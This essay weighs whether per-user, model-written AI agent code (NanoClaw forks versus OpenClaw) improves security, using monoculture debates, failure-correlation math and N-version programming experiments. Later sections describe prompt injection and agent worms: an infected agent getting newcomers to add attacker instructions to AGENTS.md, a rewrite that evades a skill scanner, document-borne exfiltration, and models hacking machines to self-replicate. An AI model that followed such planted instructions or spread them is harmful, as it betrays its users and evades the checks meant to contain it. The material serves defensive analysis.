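# Does diversity of per-user AI agent code increase or erode security?

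## Per-user agent code and the two arguments about its security

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act, for example to run shell commands, open web pages, or read and send email. The model itself only takes in and produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, passes it each new message, carries out its tool calls, stores memory between conversations and limits what it can access. Most harnesses, like other programs, come in one version that everyone installs. Since early 2026, some users have instead taken a small starting program and had a coding model (a language model that writes and edits software) change it to suit them. The result is per-user code, which is harness code that a model has generated or rewritten for one user, so installations differ.

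Programmers disagree about how giving each user different agent code affects security. Some expect the variety to stop a single attack from working on everyone. Others expect users to lose the inspection and repair that a community provides for a shared program whose code is public.

### An assistant with a mailbox

Such an agent typically does a small job. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) describes an assistant that watches a parent's inbox for mail from the children's school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due or an activity is coming up. The model selects the mail that matters, while the harness needs code to fetch mail, code to send Telegram messages, and some rule about what the model may do with email and Telegram.

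Any of that code can contain a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use. Suppose the harness saves attachments under whatever file name the sender chose, without checking it. An attacker could then email a file whose name points to a system folder, and the harness would overwrite one of the user's programs with it. That email and its attachment are an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. The same email would work against any other installation whose code has the same flaw, so it matters how many installations share their code.

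Prompt injection can work even when the code handles files correctly. The attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read. For example, a fake school newsletter might end with a line telling the assistant to forward the last twenty messages to an outside address. The model receives that line alongside the user's instructions and may act on it. Gavriel Cohen, who created the agent NanoClaw, warns that anyone in a group chat with the agent could send an injection, as part of the case for strict isolation in *Don't trust AI agents* (Cohen, 2026). The harness still matters because its permissions determine whether the model can send mail to strangers.

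### One program for everyone, or a fork for each user

OpenClaw, which the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025, follows the common-version model. A central process on the user's machine, the gateway, connects the model to its tools and to messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Signal. Users adapt it through settings and plugins, but everyone on a given release runs the same core. Rudolph counts 933 contributors and more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) for version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026. Of those contributors, 569 were new to the project. Before that release, the project had shipped 106 versions in 230 days. Users can install the latest version with a single command, `openclaw update`, according to OpenClaw's *Updating* page.

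Cohen released NanoClaw on 31 January 2026 in reaction to OpenClaw's size. Each user makes a fork, a copy of the code that then changes separately from the original. The fork can still take fixes from the original, which is called its upstream. NanoClaw's README advises against configuration files. A user who wants the assistant to answer to a different name or greet people in a particular way instead asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to edit the source. The maintainers accept only security fixes, bug fixes and clear improvements into the core and send everything else elsewhere. "Every person should have exactly the code they need to run their agent," Cohen told VentureBeat (2026).

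The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, recommended this approach in February 2026: "write the most maximally forkable repo", then add skills that turn it into any more unusual configuration someone wants. A repo, or repository, is where a project keeps its code. A skill here is a set of instructions, often with reference code, that tells a coding model how to add a capability.

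NanoClaw's small size is a large part of its appeal, since Cohen argues that users can read all of a small program, but the reported figures vary. In February 2026 VentureBeat reported roughly 500 lines for the core logic. Karpathy put the core engine at about 4,000 lines in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on 21 February in *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"*. A week later Cohen gave about 3,000 for NanoClaw and 400,000 for OpenClaw. By October 2026 NanoClaw's website listed about 29,300 lines for NanoClaw and 434,453 for OpenClaw. The early figures probably differ because people counted different parts. The October figure for NanoClaw is for a second version of the program and is about ten times Cohen's. OpenClaw was about 130 times as large as NanoClaw by Cohen's February figures, but only about 15 times as large by the October figures.

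### What happens when a user applies a skill

A new NanoClaw installation can browse the web and handle files, but it doesn't include Telegram or Gmail, so the parent in the example would have to add both. The way users add them has changed during 2026, which affects how much installations actually differ.

In the first version, adding a feature meant merging code. *NanoClaw has no features (and that's a good thing)* (Cohen, 2026) describes a skill with two layers: a text file that explains the integration, and code files that show a working implementation. NanoClaw's *Skills as Branches* describes the procedure the project used for a time. For Telegram, the steps were roughly as follows.

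1. The user types `/add-telegram` in Claude Code, which reads the skill's instructions.
2. Claude Code fetches a branch, a parallel line of the upstream code in which Telegram support is already present. As NanoClaw's earlier documentation lists them, the contents include new files, edits to existing files such as the program's entry point, additional outside libraries, and tests.
3. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, merges the branch into the user's fork. It compares both with their last common ancestor and combines the changes wherever they touch different lines.
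4. Where the skill and an earlier change touch the same lines, Git reports a conflict. Claude reads both versions, infers what each was for, and writes lines meant to serve both purposes.
5. Claude walks the user through creating a Telegram bot and storing its access token.

A fork could become unlike any other at the conflict step. For example, the parent might earlier have asked for school messages to go ahead of everything else, and Claude might have rewritten the message-routing code to do it. If the Telegram skill also edits those lines, Claude has to write a version that doesn't exist upstream. A neighbour who had asked for different changes would end up with different lines, and one who had asked for none would get the skill's code as published.

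The second version drops the merge. According to NanoClaw's *Skills* page, which describes version 2.1.4, the coding model now fetches a shared branch and copies out the Telegram adapter with its helper files and tests. The adapter is the file that translates between Telegram and the rest of the program. The model adds one line to the list of channels so the program loads the adapter at startup. It then installs one exact version of the Telegram library, builds the program, and runs a test that fails if the adapter has not registered. The setup program can carry out the mechanical steps without a model, and the model handles whatever the setup program cannot apply. The project made the change to avoid conflicts in customized installations. As a side effect, two users who run the same release of the skill receive identical Telegram adapters.

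Most code written for one person now comes from that person's later requests. In Cohen's example, a contributed Spotify skill would handle the connection to the service. One user would then ask for a way to play existing playlists, another for control over podcast speed, and the coding model would write only what each had requested. NanoClaw's customizing guide suggests that users edit the code directly until it works, then have a coding agent repackage the change as their own skill. This keeps the change separate from the core and makes upstream updates easier to merge.

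An installation therefore has three layers: a core that nearly every fork inherits, adapters that all users of a given service copy from the same place, and any code a model wrote for this user alone. The third layer ranges from almost nothing, for someone who only adds Telegram, to possibly a lot, for someone who has spent months asking for changes.

### Three meanings of "different code"

People can mean any of three things when they say that two agents run different code, and the difference would matter to an attacker.

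They may mean different features. One parent uses Telegram and Gmail, while another uses WhatsApp and no email. A flaw in the Telegram adapter cannot hurt someone who never installed it, but everyone who installed it shares the flaw. NanoClaw's current skills produce this kind of difference by design. Programs that all users share can produce some of it too. Between February and May 2026, OpenClaw began moving the heavier libraries that its plugins need out of the core, so that users without those plugins install less code.

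Diversity may mean different text for the same feature. Suppose two users each ask for podcast controls, and the coding model writes two files that do the job in the same way but with different function names and a different order of steps. A comparison would show that the files have few lines in common, but not whether they contain different mistakes. In the attachment example, both versions could trust the sender's file name, and the same malicious email would then work on both.

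Or they may mean different designs, where the installations solve the problem in different ways, as OpenClaw and NanoClaw do. As Cohen described them in February 2026, OpenClaw ran by default directly on the user's machine and relied on lists of permitted actions and on confirmation prompts, while NanoClaw ran each agent in a container, which the operating system isolates so that the agent sees only the folders the user has opened to it. A malicious command that did real damage in OpenClaw might reach very little in NanoClaw. Two NanoClaw forks, though, start from the same design and keep it unless an owner asks for something else. Variety of design also doesn't require per-user code. Karpathy's February post listed nanobot, zeroclaw, ironclaw and picoclaw as other small programs of the same general type, and users spread across all of them would have variety even if nobody changed a line.

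### The argument for diversity

A monoculture is a population of systems that run the same software and so share its flaws. The argument that per-user code would fix this has four steps.

1. A coding model changes the harness for each user, so the code differs between installations.
2. Because the code differs, the flaws in it differ.
3. Because the flaws differ, an exploit that works on one installation works on few others.
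4. An attacker who wants many victims therefore has to find many flaws and write many exploits, so attacks cost more.

Few people have argued for all four steps at once. Cohen is the clearest advocate of the first, writing that each user's NanoClaw becomes a unique tool. Cohen's argument about flaws is narrower. A program of 400,000 lines includes code for integrations that a user never switched on, which an attacker may still reach, whereas a fork contains only the integrations its owner chose. This suggests that each installation would have fewer flaws, even if every user chose the same few features. Soon after NanoClaw appeared, some programmers raised the claim about whole populations, suggesting that a more varied set of agents might resist attack better as long as each agent also had strong defenses of its own. The security technologist Bruce Schneier discusses the attacker's costs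 in an essay on "instant software", programs that a model writes on demand.

These claims concern different quantities. The flaw rate, q, is the chance that a given installation has an exploitable flaw, and the reach, f, is the share of installations on which one exploit works. Cohen's point about unused integrations is about lowering q, while the four-step argument is about lowering f. If a thousand users run a common program with a single exploitable flaw in a part that all of them run, q and f are both 1, because every installation has the flaw and one exploit works on all of them. If each user instead runs a fork with one exploitable flaw that no other fork has, q is still 1, but f falls to 0.001.

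### The argument for shared code

The opposing argument starts from shared review, in which many people or programs inspect one common code base and all its users benefit.

1. Many people read, run and test common code.
2. Their inspection finds flaws.
3. Once the maintainers have corrected a flaw, the fix reaches everyone who uses the code.
4. Per-user code gets none of this, since nobody else runs it, reads it or repairs it.

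If all of that is right, per-user code has a higher q than common code, and its flaws last longer. Programmers who disliked NanoClaw's approach made nearly the same argument. Coding models, like people, often write bugs on their first attempts, and these critics would rather start from a base that many others have already tried, read and corrected. OpenClaw appeals to its users with a similar idea of common ownership. Rudolph invites them to help build the program and to complain when the project gets something wrong.

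*The age of personalized software* (Saffron, 2025) gives the most concrete account of what is lost. Sam Saffron, a co-founder of the forum software Discourse who likes per-user code, had long put up with a confusing screen-sharing dialog in Hyprland, a Linux desktop program that depends mostly on one maintainer. Somebody had reported the problem in 2022. In November 2025, coding models produced a replacement in about an hour. They also introduced a crash on closing, which Saffron tracked down with their help. The new dialog then worked perfectly for Saffron, its only user. But Saffron is no expert in C++, the language of the code, and did not think it fair to ask the maintainer to spend hours checking machine-written code for security problems, so the replacement stayed in a private fork. Saffron calls this an accidental "anti open-source" practice and reports being both delighted and frightened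 by it.

Cohen also values inspection, arguing that open source works when a project is small enough for many people to read, and that nobody had reviewed OpenClaw's 400,000 lines. On that view, a large shared program can have many users and still not get the review that is supposed to protect them, while a NanoClaw user can at least inspect a short program personally. OpenClaw's defenders can answer that a program with hundreds of contributors has far more people who could notice a mistake than a fork whose only owner may never read the code.

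## What diversity can protect: one system, one user or a whole population

Code diversity might make a single system more reliable, keep a population of systems from failing all at once, or lower the risk to a particular user. An argument for one of these benefits doesn't establish the others. Per-user code directly offers only the second, protection for the population.

Engineers make a single system more reliable through N-version programming, in which several separately written programs process each input and the system acts on the majority answer. If the parent's school-mail assistant ran three harnesses, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of mishandling a malicious attachment, the attack would succeed only if at least two failed. The probability of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or just under 3%. Per-user code doesn't give the parent this protection, because the parent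 runs only one harness and the neighbour's harness, which never processes the parent's mail, can't outvote its mistakes.

The population does gain, provided the flaws really differ, because one exploit then reaches fewer households.

Different flaws in the neighbour's code don't fix any in the parent's. The parent's own risk falls if the fork has fewer flaws than the common program would have had, which Cohen expects from leaving out unused integrations. It also falls if attackers decide that a separate exploit for one household isn't worth the effort. Attacks that spread from agent to agent are a partial exception, because the neighbours' code affects whether such an attack reaches the parent's agent.

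### The same average loss, a different worst case

If each of N users has a probability q of running a flawed program, and we assume for now that attackers find and use every flaw, the expected number of compromised users is Nq. This holds whether or not the flaws are shared, because expected values add up even when events depend on each other. With 10,000 users and q = 0.1, the average is 1,000 victims. If everyone runs the same program, there is a 10% chance of 10,000 victims and a 90% chance of none. If every fork's flaws are independent, the number will nearly always be close to 1,000.

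The variance measures this difference. Count each installation as 1 if attackers compromise it and 0 if they don't. Each one then contributes q(1 − q) to the variance of the total. Each ordered pair of installations adds a further ρq(1 − q), where ρ is the correlation between the two. It is 0 if a flaw in one gives no information about the other, and 1 if both are always flawed or sound together. There are N(N − 1) such pairs, so if ρ is the same for all of them:

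Variance = Nq(1 − q) + N(N − 1)ρq(1 − q) = Nq(1 − q)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, gives the typical distance from the average. For 10,000 users it comes to:

| Correlation ρ | q = 0.1 (average 1,000 victims) | q = 0.15 (average 1,500 victims) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 36 |
| 0.01 | about 300 | about 360 |
| 0.3 | about 1,640 | about 1,960 |
| 1 | 3,000 | about 3,570 |

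Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the standard deviation ten times what it would be with independent flaws. In a large population, the variance is roughly the same as if users were split into 1/ρ equal groups, with identical code within each group and independent flaws between groups. At ρ = 0.3 that is little more than three groups, even if no two of the 10,000 programs have the same text.

The reach f is related to ρ, but f can be low even when ρ is high. If coding models tend to make mistakes in the same places, flaws may be correlated across forks while each flaw still needs its own exploit.

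The right-hand column assumes that per-user code gets less review and that q rises to 0.15 as a result, which would need to be tested empirically. If q does rise that much, the average loss and each user's own risk both grow by half. In return, the population is less likely to lose everyone at once. The size of that reduction depends on more than ρ, because populations with the same ρ can have different worst cases. In one simple model, all installations have the same outcome with probability ρ and independent outcomes otherwise, so the chance of losing everyone is about ρq. That is 10% for the common program (q = 0.1, ρ = 1), 4.5% for forks with q = 0.15 and ρ = 0.3, and close to zero for forks with ρ = 0. If ρ is above two thirds, the forks have both a higher average loss and a higher chance of losing everyone.

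So the parent, who has only one installation to lose, should prefer the common program in this example. An insurer that covers all 10,000 users and has reserves for 3,000 claims might reasonably prefer forks with independent flaws. It would pay out more in a typical year with forks, but it would have a one-in-ten chance of bankruptcy if all the users ran the common program.

### A shared fault without an attacker

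The formula fits best when nobody is choosing targets. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to its Falcon sensor, a program that runs deep inside the operating system and watches for attacks. The file made the sensor read a twenty-first value from a list of twenty, and Windows crashed. Macs and Linux machines did not crash. Microsoft estimated that the fault took down 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. But CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks, so the crash grounded flights and disrupted medical care in several countries.

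Among Windows machines that received the file, ρ was close to 1. A hospital's records system and an airline's crew scheduler have little code in common, but that variety didn't protect them because the fault was in a component beneath both. The private layer of a NanoClaw fork adds the same kind of variety. One user's podcast controls wouldn't protect against a fault in the core that nearly every fork inherits.

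Forks have one protection that CrowdStrike's customers lacked. Their owners choose when to take upstream changes, so a bad release would reach them at different times, and the first victims could warn the rest. This protection comes from staggered updates, which a common program can also have. After the outage, CrowdStrike promised staged releases of such files.

Because the machines shared one fault, the repair was also easier to work out. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, and one set of instructions (start in safe mode, delete the file) worked on most of the crashed machines, although staff often had to visit each one. If ten thousand systems each had a different fault, they would hardly ever all fail at the same time, but somebody would have to diagnose each fault separately.

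### The monoculture debate

Security researchers had a similar argument about Windows two decades before per-user agents. At the time, Windows accounted for 94% of consumer client software sales in the United States. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) called this a danger to society and urged governments to break the monoculture. The trade association that published it had already opposed Microsoft during the US antitrust case, though it said the paper's conclusions were independent.

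The argument rests on the difference between redundancy and diversification. A spare computer protects against random breakdowns but not against an attack on a flaw that both machines share. Only using different kinds of machines protects against that. Geer and colleagues pointed to Nimda and Slammer, two worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) that spread fast because their next targets were largely predictable. Geer's *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003) added a comparison with nature, where the richest ecosystems are the most diverse.

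RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) replied from the viewpoint of the people who run the computers. A second operating system might make a company less likely to lose everything at once, but the company's staff would have to watch two sets of vulnerabilities. The two sides were partly discussing different quantities, since Geer and colleagues wanted to lower ρ, while RedMonk worried about q, or at least about how long flaws would stay open.

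Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later found flaws in its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he argues that one operating system locked down by experts is far safer than two set up by less expert administrators. He adds that two systems are little better than one, since biological diversity comes from hundreds of varieties or millions of genomes.

The formula supports this, with a qualification. If 10,000 computers are split equally between two independent systems, each with q = 0.1, the standard deviation of the number lost falls only from 3,000 to about 2,120. The chance of losing every machine drops from 10% to 1%, but the chance of losing at least half rises from 10% to 19%, because a flaw in either system is enough to lose half.

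Per-user code could in principle supply the thousands of varieties that seemed impractical in 2010, since a coding model can write another variant with little effort. I am less confident that it addresses the point about expertise, because an owner who has never read their fork knows far less about securing it than an expert who locks down a single system.

In October 2007, the computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider gathered experts to advise the US Air Force, which planned to run nearly identical software on all new desktop computers. The workshop's report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), made the most useful contribution to the debate by sorting attacks into three classes according to what they exploit.

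Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how somebody set up a system. Uniformity helps against them because experts can put great care into one configuration that everyone uses. In a diverse population, every machine has its own configuration, and some will almost certainly be wrong. For example, a NanoClaw owner who has a coding model give the agent access to another folder is making a configuration decision alone.

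Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself, such as the unchecked file name in the attachment example. A monoculture makes these attacks worse, and diversity can help.

Diversity makes trust attacks, which exploit one machine's trust in another, more likely to succeed. Suppose five relatives' agents accept each other's messages without question, so an attacker who controls one controls them all. If all five run the same program with q = 0.1, the attacker has a 10% chance of finding a way in. If they run five independent forks, each with q = 0.1, the chance that at least one has a flaw is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If q is 0.15 for each fork, the chance is 56%.

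The workshop recommended that the Air Force go ahead with its monoculture, mainly because participants believed, without data to confirm it, that configuration attacks were the most common. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argued for combining a monoculture with automated diversity, in which a tool makes random low-level changes to each copy of a common program. People can still review the common source, which doesn't exist when a model writes each user's code separately.

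### When one infected agent infects the next

Diversity can lower the average loss as well as the worst case when attacks spread by themselves. Suppose each compromised host in a uniform population would infect R others. If the exploit works on only a share f of installations, and hosts meet at random, each compromised host infects R·f others on average. The outbreak then grows if R·f is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

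With R = 5, the threshold is f = 0.2. At f = 1, one infection leads to 5 new ones, then 25, then 125. At f = 0.3, it leads to 1.5, then 2.25, then about 3.4, so the attack still spreads, but slowly. At f = 0.1, it leads to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and an outbreak infects two hosts on average, including the first. In the standard epidemic model, an outbreak that takes hold among 10,000 hosts eventually reaches about 9,930 of them at f = 1 and about 1,750 at f = 0.3. Below the threshold, even the owner of a flawed fork is fairly safe from the worm, much as an unvaccinated person is safer among vaccinated neighbours.

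But real contacts are not random. For example, NanoClaw users who message each other over Telegram have the same adapter code. Suppose an exploit works on 15% of all installations, so that R·f is 0.75, but half of each vulnerable agent's five contacts run the same vulnerable code. Each infection then causes 2.5 more, and the attack spreads through that group. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models mixed populations with a next-generation matrix, a table of how many infections each type of agent causes in every other type.

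In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) have since built attacks of this kind against copies of the agent OpenClaw that shared a chat channel. In the simplest version, an infected agent welcomes a newcomer and asks it to copy a block of instructions into AGENTS.md, a file that OpenClaw loads at every start. The newcomer then runs the attacker's command whenever it restarts and passes the block on. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, which covered five models and three ways of delivering the instructions. Assuming five contacts per agent, Zhang and colleagues estimated that each infected agent would infect 4.20 others with the most compliant model and 2.00 with the most resistant.

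These success rates are not values of f, because every agent ran the same version of OpenClaw, but the threshold works the same way. With five contacts, the success rate would have to fall below 0.2 to stop an outbreak, and it was 0.40 even against the most resistant model. A real outbreak would probably spread more slowly, because the test channel had no other traffic and no people who might notice something odd.

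The same experiments tested a real difference in design with Hermes Agent, a separately written program that loads a skill's full instructions only when it needs them and scans skills before installation. The original attack failed on Hermes, but after Zhang and colleagues rewrote it to get past the scanner, it succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the same route on OpenClaw. At that rate, an infected agent with five contacts would still infect 2.85 others on average. Forks would offer better protection only if each one required its own rewrite of the attack, and private podcast controls would do little to stop a worm that works by getting the model to follow its instructions.

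OpenClaw's existing sandbox setting did much more. It confines the agent's tools to a temporary container, so the worm could not persist, and no attack succeeded with the sandbox on. None of the 82 public configuration files the researchers could read had enabled it. The developers of a common program could turn on such a setting for everyone. NanoClaw's forks also share its container design, but the study did not test whether those containers would stop this worm.

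Attacks can also spread between assistants that never exchange messages. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a poisoned document contains instructions for an assistant to remember a message and to send every document it later writes through the attacker's web service. The service adds a copy of the instructions to each document, where the next person's assistant reads them. In simulated groups of 30 assistants, each assistant infected early on passed the attack to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. All the assistants in a run used the same model and OpenClaw, so these are values of R for a uniform population. By the threshold rule, the outbreak would shrink if the attack failed on between a quarter and a little over half of the assistants, depending on R, provided the resistant assistants were spread evenly through the group.

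In these runs, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the infections, so a population's protection would depend heavily on whether its most widely read assistants were immune. Differences between models may also matter more than differences between harnesses. The researchers developed a separate attack text for each model, which took 4,002 test jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. Two forks that use the same model, save memories without checking them and can reach outside addresses might well be vulnerable to the same text.

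The evidence for such chains comes from test environments. OpenAI's automated attack system also found injections that models copied into emails, files and Slack messages. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) notes that this happened only in simulation and that each published example shows one agent copying the injection, not a chain of agents. In a real incident in early 2026, an attacker compromised the software package Cline and used it to install OpenClaw on about 4,000 users' machines (Lemmer-Webber, 2026, *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*). The machines all got OpenClaw through that package rather than from each other.

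Lemmer-Webber also predicted that a true agent worm would change techniques between attacks. That would undermine the threshold argument, which assumes the worm carries a fixed exploit. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that uses a language model to work out a new attack for each machine. It runs the model on computers it has already taken over. They released it on an isolated network of 33 varied machines, including Linux servers, Windows systems and small connected devices. Over seven days it copied itself to 61.8% of them on average. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, had models break into machines through four kinds of web flaw and install working copies of a model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts.

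Every machine in the network that Guan and colleagues built had a planted flaw, and none ran defensive software. The experiment therefore shows that a worm can cope with variety, but not how well it would find a few vulnerable machines among many sound ones. The growth rate of a worm that copes with variety depends on R times q times the chance that it can exploit a flaw it meets, and not on f. If forks raise the flaw rate q from 0.1 to 0.15, each infected machine would infect 50% more machines.

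## Do separately written programs fail on different inputs?

Per-user code limits the reach of an exploit only if forks have different flaws, and differently written code can still share flaws. Engineers have tested a similar premise since the 1980s, because majority voting in N-version programming relies on separately written programs failing on different inputs. Their experiments counted wrong answers rather than break-ins. The programs also had more room to differ than per-user agents do, because each programmer or coding model wrote a whole program from scratch, whereas two NanoClaw forks start from the same core.

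### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs controlled the flaps and slats of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg in Sweden. If the two programs' outputs differed, the aircraft's system disconnected itself, and the railway's signals turned red. Some engineers argued that each program could then be less reliable than a single program would have to be. Someone proposed buying the programs by mail order from hobbyists. These systems and proposals all assumed that two programs would rarely give the same wrong output.

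In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to read up to 100 points from a simulated radar, check 15 conditions, and then decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Most of the conditions were geometric, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius.

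Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Every student got a different set of tests, because a common set might have filtered out mistakes that the programs shared. The programs then ran on a million more random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 output values differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times, or on just under 1% of inputs. But they failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that revisits the experiment. Knight and Leveson counted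 1,255 such inputs. The difference is 100.51 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the students' programs failed on the same inputs even when the students worked on opposite sides of the country. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those and 613 others. If the two programs had failed independently, they would have shared an average of 0.3 failing inputs.

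The programs contained 45 faults, and about half of these involved more than one program. For example, one condition depended on whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can check this by testing whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The oversight caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another because the surrounding algorithms differed. The first program failed on all 37 inputs that made the second fail, so an attacker could have used any of them to defeat both.

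Another shared mistake had a much milder effect. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. The mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but made two or more fail on the same input only eight times. So programs can share a misconception and still fail mostly on different inputs, which is the best case for the diversity argument.

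Knight and Leveson suggested that separately written programs failed on the same inputs because some parts of any problem are harder than others. They did not blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment. They also suggested that compilers and tests may catch the mistakes peculiar to one program and leave the subtle ones that many people make. If that is right, an owner who tests a fork carefully would mostly remove flaws that no other fork has. The fork would become safer, but its remaining flaws would be the ones an attacker could exploit in the most forks.

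The programmers were students who wrote small programs, of 327 to 1,004 lines, for one unusual problem. Knight and Leveson accepted that the result might not extend to other applications, but they pointed out that the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same faults as others. Later experiments with human programmers found much lower error rates, as Shape of Code notes, though replications again found correlated failures.

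The result is also consistent with some benefit from diversity. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that if every possible trio of the 27 programs decides by majority vote, the trios are on average about ten times as reliable as the single programs. Some trios, however, are considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### Why some inputs defeat many programs

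A year before that experiment appeared, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why to expect such a result even from programmers who never communicate. They considered all the programs that people might write for one specification and defined θ(x) as the share of those programs that fail on input x.

Now pick two of the programs at random. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Users meet many different inputs, so the overall probability of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all of them. By the definition of variance, this is:

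P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the result if the programs failed independently. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Inputs nearly always vary in difficulty, so separately written programs will tend to fail on the same ones. Littlewood and colleagues explain that one program's failure suggests the input is hard, so the next program is more likely to fail on it too.

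Suppose that half of all programs fail on each of a certain 1% of inputs, and that none fail on the rest. The mean of θ is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so a program fails on average once in 200 inputs. If programs failed independently, two would fail together with probability 0.005², or 25 times in a million. They actually fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.5², or 2,500 times in a million, which is 100 times as often. The difference between the two probabilities, 0.002475, is the variance of θ. Once one program has failed on an input, the chance that a second fails on it too is 0.5 instead of 0.005.

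In this example, a majority vote among three programs is no more reliable than a single program. On a hard input, two or three of them fail with probability 3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³ = 0.5, the same as for one program. If 60% of programs failed on the hard inputs, a majority vote among three would be wrong on 65% of them, which is worse than using one program. Eckhardt and Lee also considered a milder case, in which the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000 and no input makes more than a tenth of all programs fail. Voting among five versions then cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, while the formula for independent failures predicts a cut of more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent.

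With per-user code, if an attacker can get into any installation that fails on input x, then θ(x) is the reach f of that input, the share of installations on which it works. When the average of θ is low, most inputs do little or no harm, but the most damaging input may still work on half the installations.

### When different methods help

The formula assumes that everyone writes programs in the same general way, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. In Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, the two programs may instead come from different methods, such as different languages or testing routines. Each method has its own function, θA or θB, and the extra term becomes a covariance:

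P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose each method has its own hard 1% of inputs, on which half of its programs fail. If the two sets of hard inputs don't overlap, programs from different methods never fail together. If half of one method's hard inputs are also hard for the other, two such programs fail together on 1,250 inputs in a million, 50 times the 25 expected if failures were independent. The two rates are equal when only one in a hundred of one method's hard inputs is also hard for the other. Programs from two methods can therefore fail together far more often than if their failures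 were independent, even when most of the methods' hard inputs differ.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, use "separation" to mean keeping developers apart and hoping that they make different mistakes. They think the most one could hope for from separation is programs that fail independently, and they would not expect to achieve even that. They expect more from "forced diversity", in which a manager requires different algorithms, and still more from choosing components because one is known to be strong where the other is weak.

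Per-user code looks most like separation, because each owner works alone and nobody tells the coding model to avoid the algorithms it used for other owners. If two owners use the same model, even the separation is doubtful, because in effect the same programmer wrote both forks. OpenClaw and NanoClaw come closer to forced diversity, since their developers deliberately took different approaches to isolating the agent.

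### The same experiment with coding models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the missile specification from 1986 to 23 coding models, which they ran through five coding tools, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. They asked each model for one program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 configurations. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21, twelve never delivered the required program, five delivered one that crashed and four delivered one that gave wrong answers.

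The 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven made no mistakes. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

One very bad program accounts for most of the difference between that ratio of 3.7 and the tenfold excess among the students. It failed 10,469 times, and a program that fails so often will fail on some of the same inputs as others by chance. Without it, the prediction would fall to about 31, while the number of joint failures would barely change. The excess is clearer within each language. Each of the three had 419 joint failures, against predictions of 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal.

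Programs in different languages or from different tools often failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs in which both had failed at least once. The failing inputs were identical in 81 of 146 pairs in different languages and in 87 of 158 pairs from different tools.

Most of these failures come from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program has to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger when the points lie almost in a line. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0), but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that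 the points don't fit.

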